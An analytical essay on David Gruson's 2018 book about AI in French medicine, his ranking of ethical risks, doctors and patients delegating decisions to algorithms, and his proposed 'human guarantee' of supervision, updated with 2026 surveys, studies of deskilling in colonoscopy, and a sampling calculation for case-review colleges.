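# David Gruson's "La Machine, le Médecin et Moi" (2018): its argument about AI in medicine and its reception

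## The book, its author and the changes it expected in medicine

*La Machine, le Médecin et Moi* ("The Machine, the Doctor and Me") is a 2018 French essay about artificial intelligence in medicine. Its author, David Gruson, is a former hospital director who teaches health law. He wanted French medicine to adopt AI quickly, under light rules that keep humans supervising it, and he thought hesitation was a bigger ethical danger than the machines. Éditions de l'Observatoire published the 160-page book, priced at 16 euros, while the French parliament was preparing to revise its bioethics law.

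The book came out in late 2018, though the exact date is a little uncertain. The reviewer for Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, dated it October 2018. The Canadian bookseller Les libraires gives 4 December 2018 on its page for the book, which may be the Canadian release date. But the reviewer also places the essay six months after Gruson's novel, which came out on 19 June, and that fits December better than October.

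That review is also the best public guide to the essay's contents. It lists the topics and quotes two full sentences, and the bookseller's blurb adds the opening pitch. Gruson's reasoning has to be drawn from what he said elsewhere, above all his answers to deputies on 23 October 2018, transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 38* (2018). He probably told them much the same as he had just written, but his ranking of ethical risks and the two patient examples that go with it come from the hearing, and the reviewer mentions none of them.

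### From hospital management to an essay on AI

According to the reviewer, Gruson drew on his own career. He had advised Prime Minister François Fillon on health, run the university hospital of La Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean, and served as chief executive of the French hospital federation. By 2018 he helped direct the health chair at Sciences Po, the Paris political-science university, and taught genetics law at the Paris-Descartes medical faculty. He had also founded Ethik-IA, an academic and citizens' initiative that brought together clinicians and people who build health algorithms.

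Gruson's first book on AI, *S.A.R.R.A., une intelligence artificielle*, was a thriller set in Paris in 2025. The authorities face a possible Ebola outbreak, try to organise without alarming the public, and call in an AI program for help. In late 2014, when Gruson was running the La Réunion hospital, doctors there suspected a case of Ebola, and Le Quotidien du Médecin traces much of the novel to the nearly week-long human "(non-)management" of the risk that followed. That experience may also help explain the essay, since someone who has watched people handle an epidemic scare badly is less likely to see the existing system as the safe option.

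Gruson's views as an essayist differ from his fiction on one point. He told the deputies that science fiction had overused the theme of machines dominating people, and that the real risks were more specific.

### What medical AI could do in 2018

Gruson used "AI in health" to mean an algorithm that helps someone make a medical decision, sometimes with a robot to carry it out. He told the Assemblée nationale that the revolution was in how AI was used. He did not consider the science new, because the concept of AI dated from the 1950s and machine learning, in which a program improves as it works through data, was about thirty years old.

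Most of those uses were image recognition. Developers train an algorithm on many scans or photographs until it can pick out the signs of a disease. Gruson said the working applications were in radiology, dermatology, ophthalmology and parts of cancer medicine. In an interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, he cited mammograms, melanoma and diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). The American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, had authorised its first algorithm for retinopathy in April 2018. In France, the company Therapixel was working on mammograms. Some research projects were more ambitious. One that Ethik-IA supported, at the Imagine institute for genetic diseases, searched for the genetic causes of a family of kidney disorders in a database covering 500,000 young patients and 5 million medical reports.

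General-purpose chatbots that answer medical questions in fluent prose arrived years after Gruson's 2018 book, and that timing matters a good deal in judging his forecasts.

The coming revision of the bioethics law is what made the subject urgent. European talks on regulating AI had barely begun, Gruson told the deputies, and almost no other country had legislated, so France would go first. If it got the law right, other countries might copy it. If it got the law wrong, French developers would be stuck with it while their competitors carried on. He was so worried about time that he thought even six months spent setting up a new authority for algorithms could do France irreparable harm. That is a strong claim, and the only support he gave for it was the speed of the technology. (Parliament in the end took until 2021 to enact the revision.)

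### The changes he expected

The publisher's blurb claims that robots are already treating readers and that the science fiction of six months earlier has become reality. In a calmer summary, the reviewer writes that Gruson expected changes in health professions, medical practice and how patients move through care, along with benefits for public health and metabolic diseases.

Gruson expected doctors to use algorithms routinely in diagnosis. In his interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, he imagined a general practitioner who runs a patient's case through a specialised algorithm, doubts the result, and asks a specialist for a remote second opinion. He did not expect software to take over all medical decision-making. He also declined to join other commentators in predicting the end of radiology. He pointed out that radiologists were adapting and had set up a joint project to build a large database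 of medical images and decide for themselves where AI was useful. He thought the specialty might move towards interventional work, in which radiologists treat patients as well as reading images.

Gruson thought the health care jobs at risk were in administration, management and logistics. He based this on his study for the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, published in January 2019 as *IA et emploi en santé : quoi de neuf docteur ?* As he explained to the magazine Paroles d'Élus, the study assessed task by task what software could do in these jobs, then added up the results. The total was between 40,000 and 80,000 full-time equivalents. He gave no estimate for the medical specialties because there were too many technological unknowns.

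These figures measure exposure to automation and are easy to misread as forecasts of job losses. If software can do a third of the work of three hospital secretaries, that counts as one full-time equivalent, but all three may keep their jobs. Gruson attached no date to either estimate in the interview, and the top of the range is double the bottom. The figures support his claim about which jobs would change first better than any claim about how many people would lose theirs.

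Gruson came back to the gains in public health so often that I think they mattered most to him as an administrator.

Gruson complained that France held excellent health data and hardly used them. Insurance records were kept in one set of databases and scans in radiologists' offices and hospitals, and the systems were not linked. He told Paroles d'Élus that the reason to adopt AI should be better care, including fewer procedures that do patients no good, rather than lower costs.

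According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, Gruson's essay placed France behind the American giants (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft) and the Chinese ones (Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi) in the competition over AI, and described France's legal and ethical thinking as embryonic. He feared that France would soon have to accept tools that others had designed. At the hearing he said more bluntly that France could not compete in general-purpose AI for health because the leaders were too far ahead. He said it could still build the reference algorithm for a particular specialty, such as radiology or dermatology, and connect it to systems from elsewhere.

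### His ranking of ethical risks

Gruson described the ethical issues to the deputies as a three-level pyramid, with the most important, the failure to innovate, at the top. The second level was over-regulation, which would push patients and doctors towards foreign tools. The third was the dangers of AI itself, which were that doctors and patients might stop really deciding and that the system might neglect the individual for the sake of the many.

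Gruson put the harm from not using data ahead of the dangers of AI, where most people would start. His reason was opportunity cost. He argued that the harm from not using data was already happening and measurable, while the harm from AI was, in 2018, mostly potential. He knew of no case in which pure machine learning had injured a patient. He therefore concluded that a law that slowed AI to prevent potential harm would prolong the harm already occurring.

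Gruson's example of actual harm was kidney failure, which requires a transplant or dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood. Many patients could have dialysis at home. But Gruson told the Assemblée nationale that the French payment system overvalued sessions in large hospital centres, so patients ended up going there three times a week, which directly disrupted their work and family life, even though home dialysis or a transplant was often medically better for them. Comparing the number of people with kidney failure in each area with the share who get a transplant or home dialysis shows where something is going wrong.

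The case is a good example of a bad system but a weaker example of a need for AI. Gruson partly conceded this when he said that he had in mind simple comparisons of public-health data, not a very elaborate form of AI. The trouble was also caused by a payment rule. Comparing areas can reveal the effect of such a rule, but somebody still has to change it, and he said the government had already taken the matter up in its health plan and in the social security budget. The case shows that ignoring data can hurt patients, but not that rules on diagnostic algorithms would have hurt these patients.

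To illustrate over-regulation, Gruson described a hypothetical patient whose family doctor suspects diabetic retinopathy and offers to refer him to an ophthalmologist. The patient would rather have the picture of the back of his eye, so that he can email it to a company across the Atlantic whose algorithm is reputed to be extremely reliable. He thus bypasses the French health system and gets his diagnosis from an algorithm that is not subject to French or European ethical rules. Gruson argued that if better-off patients buy their diagnoses abroad and the rest cannot afford to, this threatens the principle of solidarity on which French social security rests.

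Each step is plausible, but the link between the patient's email and French regulation is weak. The story counts against over-regulation only if the patient goes abroad because France has no equivalent tool, and France lacks the tool because of its rules. But Gruson had other explanations for the French lag, including disconnected databases and a late start in computing generally. The retinopathy algorithm that inspired the example had also gone through the American regulator.

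### What patients were doing by late 2026

Eight years on, patients do take their medical questions to AI without waiting for a doctor. Half of French people, and 82% of under-35s, use it for health questions before, after and sometimes instead of a consultation, according to a survey presented on 5 November 2026 by Acsel, a French digital-economy association, and reported in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Diagnostic contesté, traitement refusé*. An OpinionWay poll for the drug company Pfizer suggests a more modest shift. Doctors were still the first people 18-to-24-year-olds turned to with a health problem, although AI now rivalled traditional sources for information, according to What's Up Doc's *Santé des 18-24 ans* (2026).

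Gruson was right that patients would go around the system, but less right about the reason. Yophy (2026), reporting on a new survey on 2 December in *Une IA à la place du médecin ?*, linked the habit to the difficulty of getting an appointment and the appeal of an assistant that answers within seconds at any hour. These explanations concern a shortage of doctors' time, and nothing in the findings suggests that patients chose a chatbot because strict French rules had kept a better French tool off the market.

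The tool also differs. Gruson's patient sends a scan to a specialised algorithm with a strong record on one disease, while the patient of 2026 types a question into a chatbot that takes questions on any subject. The best-known chatbots are American, which fits his fear of dependence, but they are general-purpose AI, a field in which he had told the deputies France could not compete. An excellent French algorithm for retinas would not have stopped these patients from using American chatbots. Acsel also found a divide by age, whereas Gruson had worried about one based on money.

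Gruson's worry about safety has held up better. On 25 November 2026 the French medicines agency (ANSM) warned in *Médicaments et traitements* that AI advice about medicines can be dangerous. The agency had counted eight incidents between 2024 and 2026 in people who had used AI, one of whom needed hospital treatment, according to What's Up Doc's *Surdosages, erreurs de traduction... Quand l'IA se trompe sur les médicaments* (2026). Most involved a wrong dose, according to Claereboudt's *Surdosages, erreurs médicamenteuses* (2026). People took too much paracetamol and migraine medication, among other medicines. The agency advised checking every chatbot answer against the leaflet in the box or with a health professional, according to Loupia's *L'ANSM alerte sur les conseils de l'IA pour doser les médicaments* (2026).

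Eight reported cases is a tiny number next to half the population, but the true figure could be much higher, as Jonniaux (2026) noted in *L'ANSM lance une alerte après plusieurs erreurs médicales liées à l'IA*. We can't calculate a rate of harm from this count, and it leaves out any good the same chatbots did, such as sending someone to a doctor in time.

The French health authorities have meanwhile chosen to advise the public. In guidance from June, HAS (2026), the public body for quality of care, described generative AI as a tool for information and orientation that neither diagnoses nor prescribes. It explained that the system gives the answers it estimates to be most probable, and that these may contain errors such as invented sources. This approach is far less restrictive than the over-regulation Gruson feared, and patients use the foreign tools anyway.

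The eight cases weaken one of Gruson's reasons for putting the dangers of AI at the bottom of the pyramid, which was that they were still theoretical. They are now real for patients who follow a chatbot's advice on doses. The harm of leaving health data unused may still be larger, but none of the 2026 figures measure it. Defending the ranking now requires a comparison of two real harms, which Gruson's 2018 argument did not include.

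## How doctors and patients could stop deciding

Gruson considered AI itself less dangerous than using too little of it, but he still described its dangers in some detail. Doctors could hand over the medical decision, patients could hand over their consent, and the system could neglect an unusual patient for the benefit of the majority. He called the first two "risks of delegation", in which doctors and patients keep their full legal rights but gradually stop using them.

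This account comes from the October 2018 hearing. The reviewer for Le Quotidien du Médecin writes that the essay sets out the risks and abuses to expect without clear regulation, but the reviewer doesn't list them. The word "dehumanisation" does not appear in the review or in the sentences it quotes from the book, and Gruson did not use it when he listed the dangers for the deputies. His narrower concern at the hearing was whether a person still really makes each decision.

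The essay probably does cover delegation. Gruson told the deputies that Ethik-IA had worked to define these risks and that the CCNE, France's national ethics committee, had taken them up in its opinion of September 2018. (This is weaker support than it sounds, because he had co-led the committee's working group on AI.)

### The doctor as button-pusher

The first danger Gruson describes is that doctors could come to defer to a good algorithm. The algorithm might propose a treatment with 99% certainty, based on hundreds of thousands of past cases. The doctor would be free to reject it, but has seen far fewer cases and would need a strong reason. Gruson told the Assemblée nationale that the doctor might then become a "presse-bouton", a button-pusher, in practice though not in law. A later article on his views in Le Quotidien du Médecin said this would mean losing decisions that draw on the doctor's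 training, experience and dealings with the patient.

Following such an algorithm is usually right, which is a problem for this example. If the algorithm is right in 99 cases out of 100 and a doctor disagrees with it in five of the 100, the doctor is wrong in at least four of those five. A doctor who nearly always approves the algorithm's proposal may therefore be practising good medicine.

The doctor has to look closely enough at each recommendation to catch the one in a hundred that is wrong. But the patient's file records an approval the same way whether or not the doctor looked carefully, which makes the danger hard to measure and to regulate. *Implications juridiques et éthiques des algorithmes d'intelligence artificielle* (Besse, Besse-Patin and Castets-Renard, 2021) cites a European rule that protects people from significant decisions based exclusively on automated processing. A doctor's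 click takes the decision outside that rule, at least formally, even if the doctor gave it no thought.

The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia described a related danger in an interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, saying that if machines decide in the doctor's place, the doctor will eventually lose professional skills and merely carry out orders. But he was much less pessimistic about what would happen, because he expected AI to help doctors search the medical literature. That use leaves the decision to the doctor. A lot therefore depends on which kind of product hospitals buy, since a tool that proposes one treatment encourages the doctor to accept it.

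### Do doctors lose their skills?

Loss of skill is easier to test than inattention, because researchers can let doctors work with AI for a while and then see how they perform without it. The most useful results so far come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths that could turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the video the doctor is watching.

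In a 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

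*Augmentation or erosion?*, a survey of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of skill loss beyond this study. It notes that the study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients, the season or some other trend could explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill they built up over years. If the effect is real, it may have more to do with attention than with forgotten knowledge.

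A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), got a different result. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

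Among the six experienced doctors, who had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, the share of examinations that found a polyp hardly changed, from 28.3% before AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then slipped to 36.3% without it. That last average was inflated because the three doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the final phase. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were almost the same as before AI (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no change). The researchers had hoped that doctors would learn from the software, but they found neither learning nor loss of skill.

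The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The odds ratio for the experienced Norwegian doctors was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval rules out a decline as steep as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one. The teams also counted different things, adenomas in Poland and larger polyps in Norway. Since the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with the software than without it, perhaps they never came to rely on it.

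Neither study directly tests Gruson's claim about the button-pusher. The software in the studies marks a spot on a screen for the doctor to judge, whereas Gruson's algorithm proposes a treatment. To test his claim, researchers would have to mix wrong proposals with right ones and count how many of the wrong ones doctors approve. The colonoscopy results bear on the claim more indirectly, because a doctor who has become worse at spotting problems without the software is less likely to catch the hundredth case. So far, I consider that loss of skill possible but unproven.

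### "A signature"

In November 2026, the UFML-S, a French union of independent doctors, attacked the British online-care company HealthHero in a press release covered by Gènéthique's *IA en santé* (2026). The union said the patient turns into a line of code and the doctor into "a signature". It based this complaint on a shortage of time, citing a pace of 50 patients an hour, or 72 seconds each.

HealthHero does advertise something close to what the union describes. Its tool for clinicians drafts prescriptions, transcribes notes and prepares the paperwork, and the company promotes it with the line "You just review and confirm". A person stays in the process, as Gruson wanted. Seventy-two seconds may be enough for that person to renew a familiar prescription, but it is hard to see how it could be enough for a new and worrying symptom.

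The union has a stake in the matter, since its members could lose patients to such services, and a slogan is not evidence of how clinicians behave. But its complaint adds a second cause to Gruson's account, in which doctors stop deciding because the algorithm is so impressive. The union suggests they may stop because their schedule leaves no time to decide, which could happen even with a mediocre algorithm. This also changes who is responsible, because the employer or the platform sets the pace.

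A month later the union objected to another product. Doctolib, the French appointment-booking company, plans to launch an assistant that answers patients' health questions directly. The UFML-S fears that such tools will gradually replace doctors, according to What's Up Doc's *Doctolib lance un assistant IA pour les patients* (2026). This fear goes beyond what Gruson meant by delegation, since no doctor would be in the conversation at all.

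### Consent and the Netflix comparison

Gruson told the Assemblée nationale that a patient's consent could gradually wear away, and compared this to his own use of Netflix, a comparison he called trivial. Netflix offers him a series that has satisfied 99% of viewers. The more of its suggestions he watches, the more its algorithm learns about him, until it can predict what he wants to see before he knows it himself. He can always say no, but in practice he does so less and less.

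The comparison with Netflix shows how a free choice can turn into a habit, but most patients aren't in a viewer's position. A viewer makes hundreds of small choices and knows by the end of the evening whether a suggestion was good. Someone with a new cancer diagnosis may choose a treatment once and never find out how the alternative would have gone. The algorithm's proposal is also based on other patients' results, which don't show whether this patient would trade a few months of life for fewer side effects. A patient who gives in is more likely to do so because 99% is hard to argue with than because the system has learned their tastes.

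I think the doctor is the person most like the Netflix viewer. The doctor sees one suggestion after another, finds nearly all of them good, and has less reason each time to look elsewhere. People with a chronic illness who get daily advice from an app are in nearly the same position. For a single serious decision, the comparison is more useful as a warning to the doctor than as a description of the patient.

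On one view, consent is no different when the doctor relies on AI, because an algorithm is another instrument. Patients already agree to treatments based on blood tests, scans and clinical guidelines that they couldn't check for themselves. They agree to the operation or the drug, and they trust the doctor to have reached the advice sensibly. French law already requires consent before treatment, and Gruson saw no reason to change that principle for AI.

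That seems right as long as the doctor can explain the advice. A doctor can normally say why a guideline recommends a drug and why it does or doesn't suit the patient. Nobody can explain the advice of some algorithms in this way, and Besse and colleagues treat this opacity as one of the main problems for free and informed consent. A patient who asks why a treatment was recommended then gets a percentage, which doesn't help much in deciding whether to refuse it.

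A second difference follows from the first danger. A patient who trusts a doctor's judgment is relying on the doctor to have used it. If the doctor has merely accepted the AI's advice without assessing it, the patient probably doesn't know, and may sincerely consent while being mistaken about who decided. The two delegations are therefore less separate than Gruson's list suggests, and a careful doctor protects the patient against both.

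Patients' behavior by late 2026 is some evidence against this concern. Le Quotidien du Médecin's headline on the Acsel survey mentioned contested diagnoses and refused treatments. These patients are hardly passive with their doctors. But patients who refuse a treatment because a chatbot advised against it may also be delegating the decision, to the chatbot instead of the doctor. To tell, we would need to know whether they used the chatbot's answer to ask better questions or simply obeyed it.

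### The patient who does not fit

The third danger is a conflict between the individual and the group. Gruson defined machine learning as an algorithm's ability, as it processes data, to discard "aberrant" values that lie too far from the centre to serve the program's goal. He argued that in medicine those values represent people, so a system that keeps discarding them could stop taking some patients' situations into account.

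This is wrong as a definition of machine learning. Besse and colleagues distinguish several kinds of learning. Most everyday applications, including diagnostic aids, use supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from examples with known answers to predict a category or a quantity. Anomaly detection, which aims to find unusual cases, is a separate task. Developers may remove strange values before training a system, but that is a choice they make about the data.

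Gruson also conflated outliers with patients who have rare diseases. An outlier is a value far from the others. It may be a typing error, such as a weight of 700 kilograms, which is best deleted. It may also belong to a patient with an ordinary illness. A very tall man with pneumonia is an outlier in height, but that shouldn't matter much to an algorithm reading his chest scan. A patient with a rare disease may have test results that are individually normal and unusual only in combination, so a rule that deleted extreme values would leave that patient in.

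His worry survives in a different form, because developers usually train an algorithm to make as few errors as possible across all the examples, and rare patients contribute little to the total. In simple terms:

overall error = (share of common cases × error in common cases) + (share of rare cases × error in rare cases)

If 1,000 of 100,000 patients have an unusual form of a disease, an algorithm that gets all 1,000 wrong and everyone else right is still correct 99% of the time. Nobody has discarded these patients, but they count for only one hundredth of the score, so a developer who looks only at the score has little reason to do better by them. The doctor in Gruson's first example therefore has good reason to hesitate, because an algorithm that is right for 99% of all patients can be wrong for every patient like the one being treated.

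But machine learning can also help patients with rare conditions, if someone uses it for that purpose. Gruson gave the example of the Imagine institute's research on genetic kidney disorders. A single doctor may see very few such patients in a career, but a large database can include enough of them to show a pattern.

His end-of-life example raises a different problem, which comes from a value judgment rather than a statistical quirk. He said that for patients close to death, we might come to consider it more efficient, in the interest of the greatest number, to stop offering a very expensive treatment. An algorithm may predict that the treatment will add little time, but someone has to decide that so little time isn't worth the price, and either build that judgment into the program's goal or apply it afterwards. Health systems make such choices without AI too, but AI adds the danger that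 the doctor and the family could mistake a decision about money for a medical finding, and so not know there is anything to contest.

Gruson suggested to the deputies that the conflict between the individual and the group should probably not be treated as a matter of good or bad. He expected AI to make the health system better and more efficient, but with some risk to individuals. His view is reasonable as a description of a trade-off, but much less convincing for his own example, because whether to stop offering a dying person a treatment in order to help others is clearly a moral question.

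### When good results hide the harm

Finally, Gruson argued that the three dangers could combine, and that AI's success would make them hard to see. If AI improves care enough, people will be too satisfied overall to notice what is going wrong. He returned to the example of Netflix, where the service is good enough that he has to make an effort to remember everything he misses when he watches only what it suggests.

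The example of the 1,000 patients shows that this can happen and suggests how to look for it. The failure is visible in separate results for each group of patients, but not in an overall score. Gruson's comparison of areas in the kidney-failure case worked the same way. Delegation by doctors requires other checks, such as testing how they perform when the software is off or wrong.

This point weakens the case for his ranking, though, which relied partly on the dangers of AI still being theoretical in 2018. If good results tend to hide those dangers, the fact that nobody had seen them yet is weak evidence that they were small. Hospitals were also using few such systems at the time, so there had been little opportunity for harm to occur.

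## The rules Gruson proposed, including the human guarantee

Good results can mask harm, which people find only if they look for it. Gruson wanted people to keep checking algorithms for as long as hospitals used them, with very little of this written into law. He called the approach "positive regulation". Its central idea is the human guarantee (*garantie humaine*), which makes the use of AI in care conditional on human supervision. Gruson (2022), in *Pilotage par les données et l'IA en santé*, still put the guarantee at the centre of his approach.

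The human guarantee came out of Gruson's fiction. Allouche (2021), in *Le principe de garantie humaine du numérique en santé*, a master's thesis that draws on a conversation with Gruson, reports that he couldn't make the vaccine-producing AI in his novel believable without imagining people to supervise it. People close to him who read the draft pointed out that the idea might be useful in law. By January 2018, Ethik-IA was publicly promoting the guarantee and a duty to tell patients about the algorithm, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Intelligence artificielle et santé, les propositions d'Ethik A* (2018).

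### The five keys

Ethik-IA then set out its rules as "five keys". Gruson (2019), in *Ethics and artificial intelligence in healthcare, towards positive regulation*, dates them to February 2018. The CCNE's *Numérique & santé* (2018), the report of the working group he co-led, reprints the same text with the date of March. In condensed form the keys are:

1. Doctors tell patients beforehand that AI will play a part in their care, and still obtain their consent. Vulnerable patients get extra protection.
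2. People regularly check the AI's proposals, picking some cases deliberately and others at random. A patient or a health professional can also ask for a second human medical opinion.
3. The rules for processing health data in bulk depend on how sensitive the data are.
4. Health professionals keep their existing ethical duties when they use AI. Part of the efficiency gains pays for training and for help with changing jobs.
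5. An independent outside authority supervises all this, commissions regular studies of AI's effects and supports research on how to regulate it.

There is little evidence that the book itself presents these keys. The review in Le Quotidien du Médecin confirms that Gruson defends "positive regulation" there. It quotes him complaining that technology is changing faster than society's ability to regulate it, and arguing that France would gain a competitive advantage from AI that is both medically effective and ethically responsible. The reviewer mentions neither the five keys nor the human guarantee, and the blurb at Les libraires mentions ethical risks but lists no rules. The book probably includes some version of the keys, since they were Gruson's main proposal and he published it the same year. The details below come from his other statements.

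Of the five rules, the one on sensitive data had the most practical work behind it. In July 2018 the Imagine institute presented a draft standard for using AI on genomic data, prepared over six months with Ethik-IA. The standard would create a more secure zone where researchers could combine genetic and clinical data much more easily. Gruson told the Assemblée nationale that French law stopped data managers who weren't clinicians from using clinical data in this kind of research, which he called a real blockage. So he meant the grading to loosen some rules and tighten others.

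The promise on jobs is vaguer. The text doesn't specify a percentage or who would collect the money, and a hospital in deficit has other uses for its savings.

Gruson wanted outside supervision but warned that a new authority would take time to set up, so he proposed using existing bodies. HAS, or perhaps the French standards association AFNOR, would validate good-practice guidance, and each user of an algorithm would work with a private "quality guarantor". But validating guidance does not ensure that anyone checks whether hospitals follow it, and if a hospital pays its own guarantor, the supervision is less independent than Gruson promises in his fifth key. He also wanted a foundation to fund research on regulation, with public and private money and strict rules on conflicts of interest. He thought a few hundred thousand euros would be enough to start.

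### Why only two changes to the law

Gruson asked Parliament to add to the bioethics law the principle of the human guarantee and a duty to tell patients beforehand that an algorithm would be used. He thought existing law could cover nearly everything else. The European data-protection regulation had just taken effect, French law already required consent to treatment, and judges could deal with disputes. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Ethik IA prône la régulation*, Gruson said Ethik-IA wanted a framework "sans trop de verrous" (without too many locks).

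Gruson also preferred guidance because nobody yet knew how best to supervise a medical algorithm. In his article for Soins, he argued that the law should state the human guarantee in general terms so that doctors and patients could work out methods themselves.

The CCNE working group gave another reason, this one legal. In December 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that software which uses a patient's data to detect problems such as excessive doses is a medical device. Under that ruling, the European CE mark is enough to put such software into service, so an extra French authorisation was unnecessary. France therefore had little room to impose its own approval process on algorithms. It had more room to regulate how doctors use them, and both of Gruson's changes concern that use.

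A patient who doesn't know that an algorithm was involved can't ask for a human to check it, so the second opinion in the second key depends on the duty to inform in the first. Still, patients can't tell from a notice that AI was used how carefully the doctor considered the result. The working group also warned against splitting consent into too many separate requests for digital tools. If every scan comes with the same sentence about algorithms, patients will soon stop reading it.

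General wording also has a drawback, because a hospital could claim to satisfy a law that merely requires human supervision by having a doctor click "approve". The working group partly anticipated this and added to Ethik-IA's text that the health professional must keep final control of the decision. This protects the doctor's right to decide but doesn't ensure that the doctor exercises it.

### A second opinion by telemedicine

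Gruson told deputies in September 2019 that humans should step in at "critical points" and that checking every step an algorithm takes would block innovation, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 30* (2019). Some of those points come while developers are designing the algorithm. He proposed two methods for the period when doctors are using it on patients.

In one method, a specialist gives a remote second opinion on a single patient before treatment, as in Gruson's example of the general practitioner. A patient with doubts can also request one. Ethik-IA developed this "telemedicine of human guarantee" with the French telemedicine society. Gruson told the deputies in 2018 that it would help the first doctor step back from the algorithm's proposal.

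The service is useful for a doctor who already has doubts, but a doctor who just pushes the button has none and so never calls. The patient can call instead, but most patients can't easily tell a doubtful proposal from a sound one. A rule that sent a few cases to a second doctor, whether or not anyone was worried, would catch more unsound proposals but take up specialists' time. Gruson suggested something close to this in Soins, writing that national or international standards could require regular human verification of an algorithm.

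He also had commercial hopes for the service. In the same article he predicted that algorithms would sooner or later propose diagnoses routinely and that medicine would need less and less human diagnosis. French specialists could then sell their second opinions abroad, though it is unclear where they would keep up their own skills with less diagnosis left to humans.

### The college and its thirty files

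The other method, the human guarantee college (*collège de garantie humaine*), reviews groups of cases after the event. A hospital, or several in the same area, would bring together doctors, other care staff and patient representatives. Every two or three months they would take 20 or 30 files in which an algorithm had given a diagnosis and ask what humans would have done without it. They would look for medical errors and for signs of the dangers Gruson had described, such as doctors approving everything the algorithm proposed.

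In *Des cas d'usage très concrets en ophtalmologie, dermatologie, radiologie, aux urgences* (Le Quotidien du Médecin), Gruson compared the college to the meetings French hospitals already hold, where specialists from several disciplines discuss a patient's case. The members would choose some files because something had gone wrong and others at random. In 2019 he added medical severity and risk factors as reasons to choose a file. If the college found a fault, the producer would have to correct it.

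The college has a clear advantage over the second opinion because it doesn't wait for the treating doctor to have doubts. But it usually reviews a patient's file too late to help that patient. Gruson also did not tell the deputies in 2018, or readers of Soins, how many errors should lead a hospital to stop using an algorithm, or who would have the power to switch it off while the producer corrected it.

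How much could 30 files reveal? The following calculation is the writer's own and does not come from Gruson. If an algorithm gets a share *p* of its proposals wrong, and the college draws *n* files at random, then:

chance of at least one error in the sample = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 2% of proposals are wrong, the chance that at least one of 30 files contains a wrong proposal is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. The table also shows the chance over a year for the busiest college Gruson described, which would meet every two months and read 30 files each time.

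| Share of proposals that are wrong | At least one error in 30 files | At least one error in 180 files (a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | over 99% |
| 2% | 45% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 16% |

The calculation assumes that the college draws files at random, that the error rate stays constant, that errors occur independently, and that members recognise every error they see. The last assumption is generous, because a tumour the algorithm missed may not become apparent for months, and human reviewers could miss it for the same reason the algorithm did. If they recognise only half the errors, the 45% falls to about 26%.

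A college can therefore expect to find common errors within a year, but it could work for a decade without finding an error that affects one patient in a thousand. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would need to read about 3,000 files, which would take nearly 17 years at 180 a year. A sample with no errors is also weak evidence that an algorithm is accurate, since one that is wrong almost 10% of the time still has about a 5% chance of making no errors in 30 files.

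Detecting a change is harder still, and Gruson wanted the college to notice when an algorithm got worse over time. Suppose the college raises the alarm whenever it finds two or more errors among 30 files. If the error rate rose from 2% to 5%, the college would raise the alarm at only about 45% of its meetings. If the rate stayed at 2%, which may be acceptable, it would still raise the alarm at about 12% of them.

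Small groups of patients are easy to miss in the same way. If 1% of patients have an unusual form of a disease, about three in four random samples of 30 files will include none of them. The college therefore needs Gruson's plan to choose some files deliberately. It will learn much more from 30 files if it seeks out rare cases and severe outcomes than if it relies on chance. But it can't use those files to estimate the overall error rate, and it can choose files by adverse event only when someone has noticed and reported the event. The hospital would also need statistics on all its cases, and the college could then spend its time on the ones that look strange.

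### Consent to treatment and consent to sharing data

Gruson wanted good-practice guidance to do the work on consent, and he suggested two quite different tools to the Assemblée nationale.

The more flexible rule is consent in advance. An algorithm may use one set of symptoms to lay out several possible courses of care, some of which will never happen, and it may leave less time between steps. Gruson proposed asking the patient early on to agree to a range of options. For example, a patient with a suspicious scan might agree to a biopsy and, if the result is bad, to an operation. This saves time, but the patient accepts the operation before knowing the result. It could worsen the erosion of consent that Gruson feared, because nobody has to ask again after the first signature. The doctor could go back to the patient when the operation becomes a real prospect, but that would lose most of the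 time saved.

The more protective tool is the trusted person (*personne de confiance*), whom French law already allows patients to name, though Gruson thought too few used this right. He wanted the trusted person to help patients, including elderly or disabled people, understand an algorithm's proposal and form a view on it. He thought trained members of patient associations could sometimes take the role. France Assos Santé, a federation of patient associations, had told the CCNE working group that it feared algorithms would take poor account of patients' preferences. A trusted person can help with this because a relative may know that the patient dreads another stay in hospital, even if the relative is no better placed than the patient to dispute a 99% certainty.

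France was planning a national platform, the Health Data Hub, to bring together health records that different bodies held separately. Gruson told the deputies that once the state had secured the platform, the law could perhaps presume that patients agreed to share their data to improve care. France already presumes consent to organ donation after death.

Presumed consent to data sharing is hard to reconcile with Gruson's fear that patients would stop refusing treatment, because it depends on most people not refusing. But less is at stake in sharing data, which adds one record to millions, than in accepting treatment, which may mean an operation. Gruson's concern for unusual patients is also a good reason to presume consent. If the database includes only people who fill in a form, it may leave out the oldest, the sickest and those least comfortable with paperwork, and algorithms will learn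 least about them.

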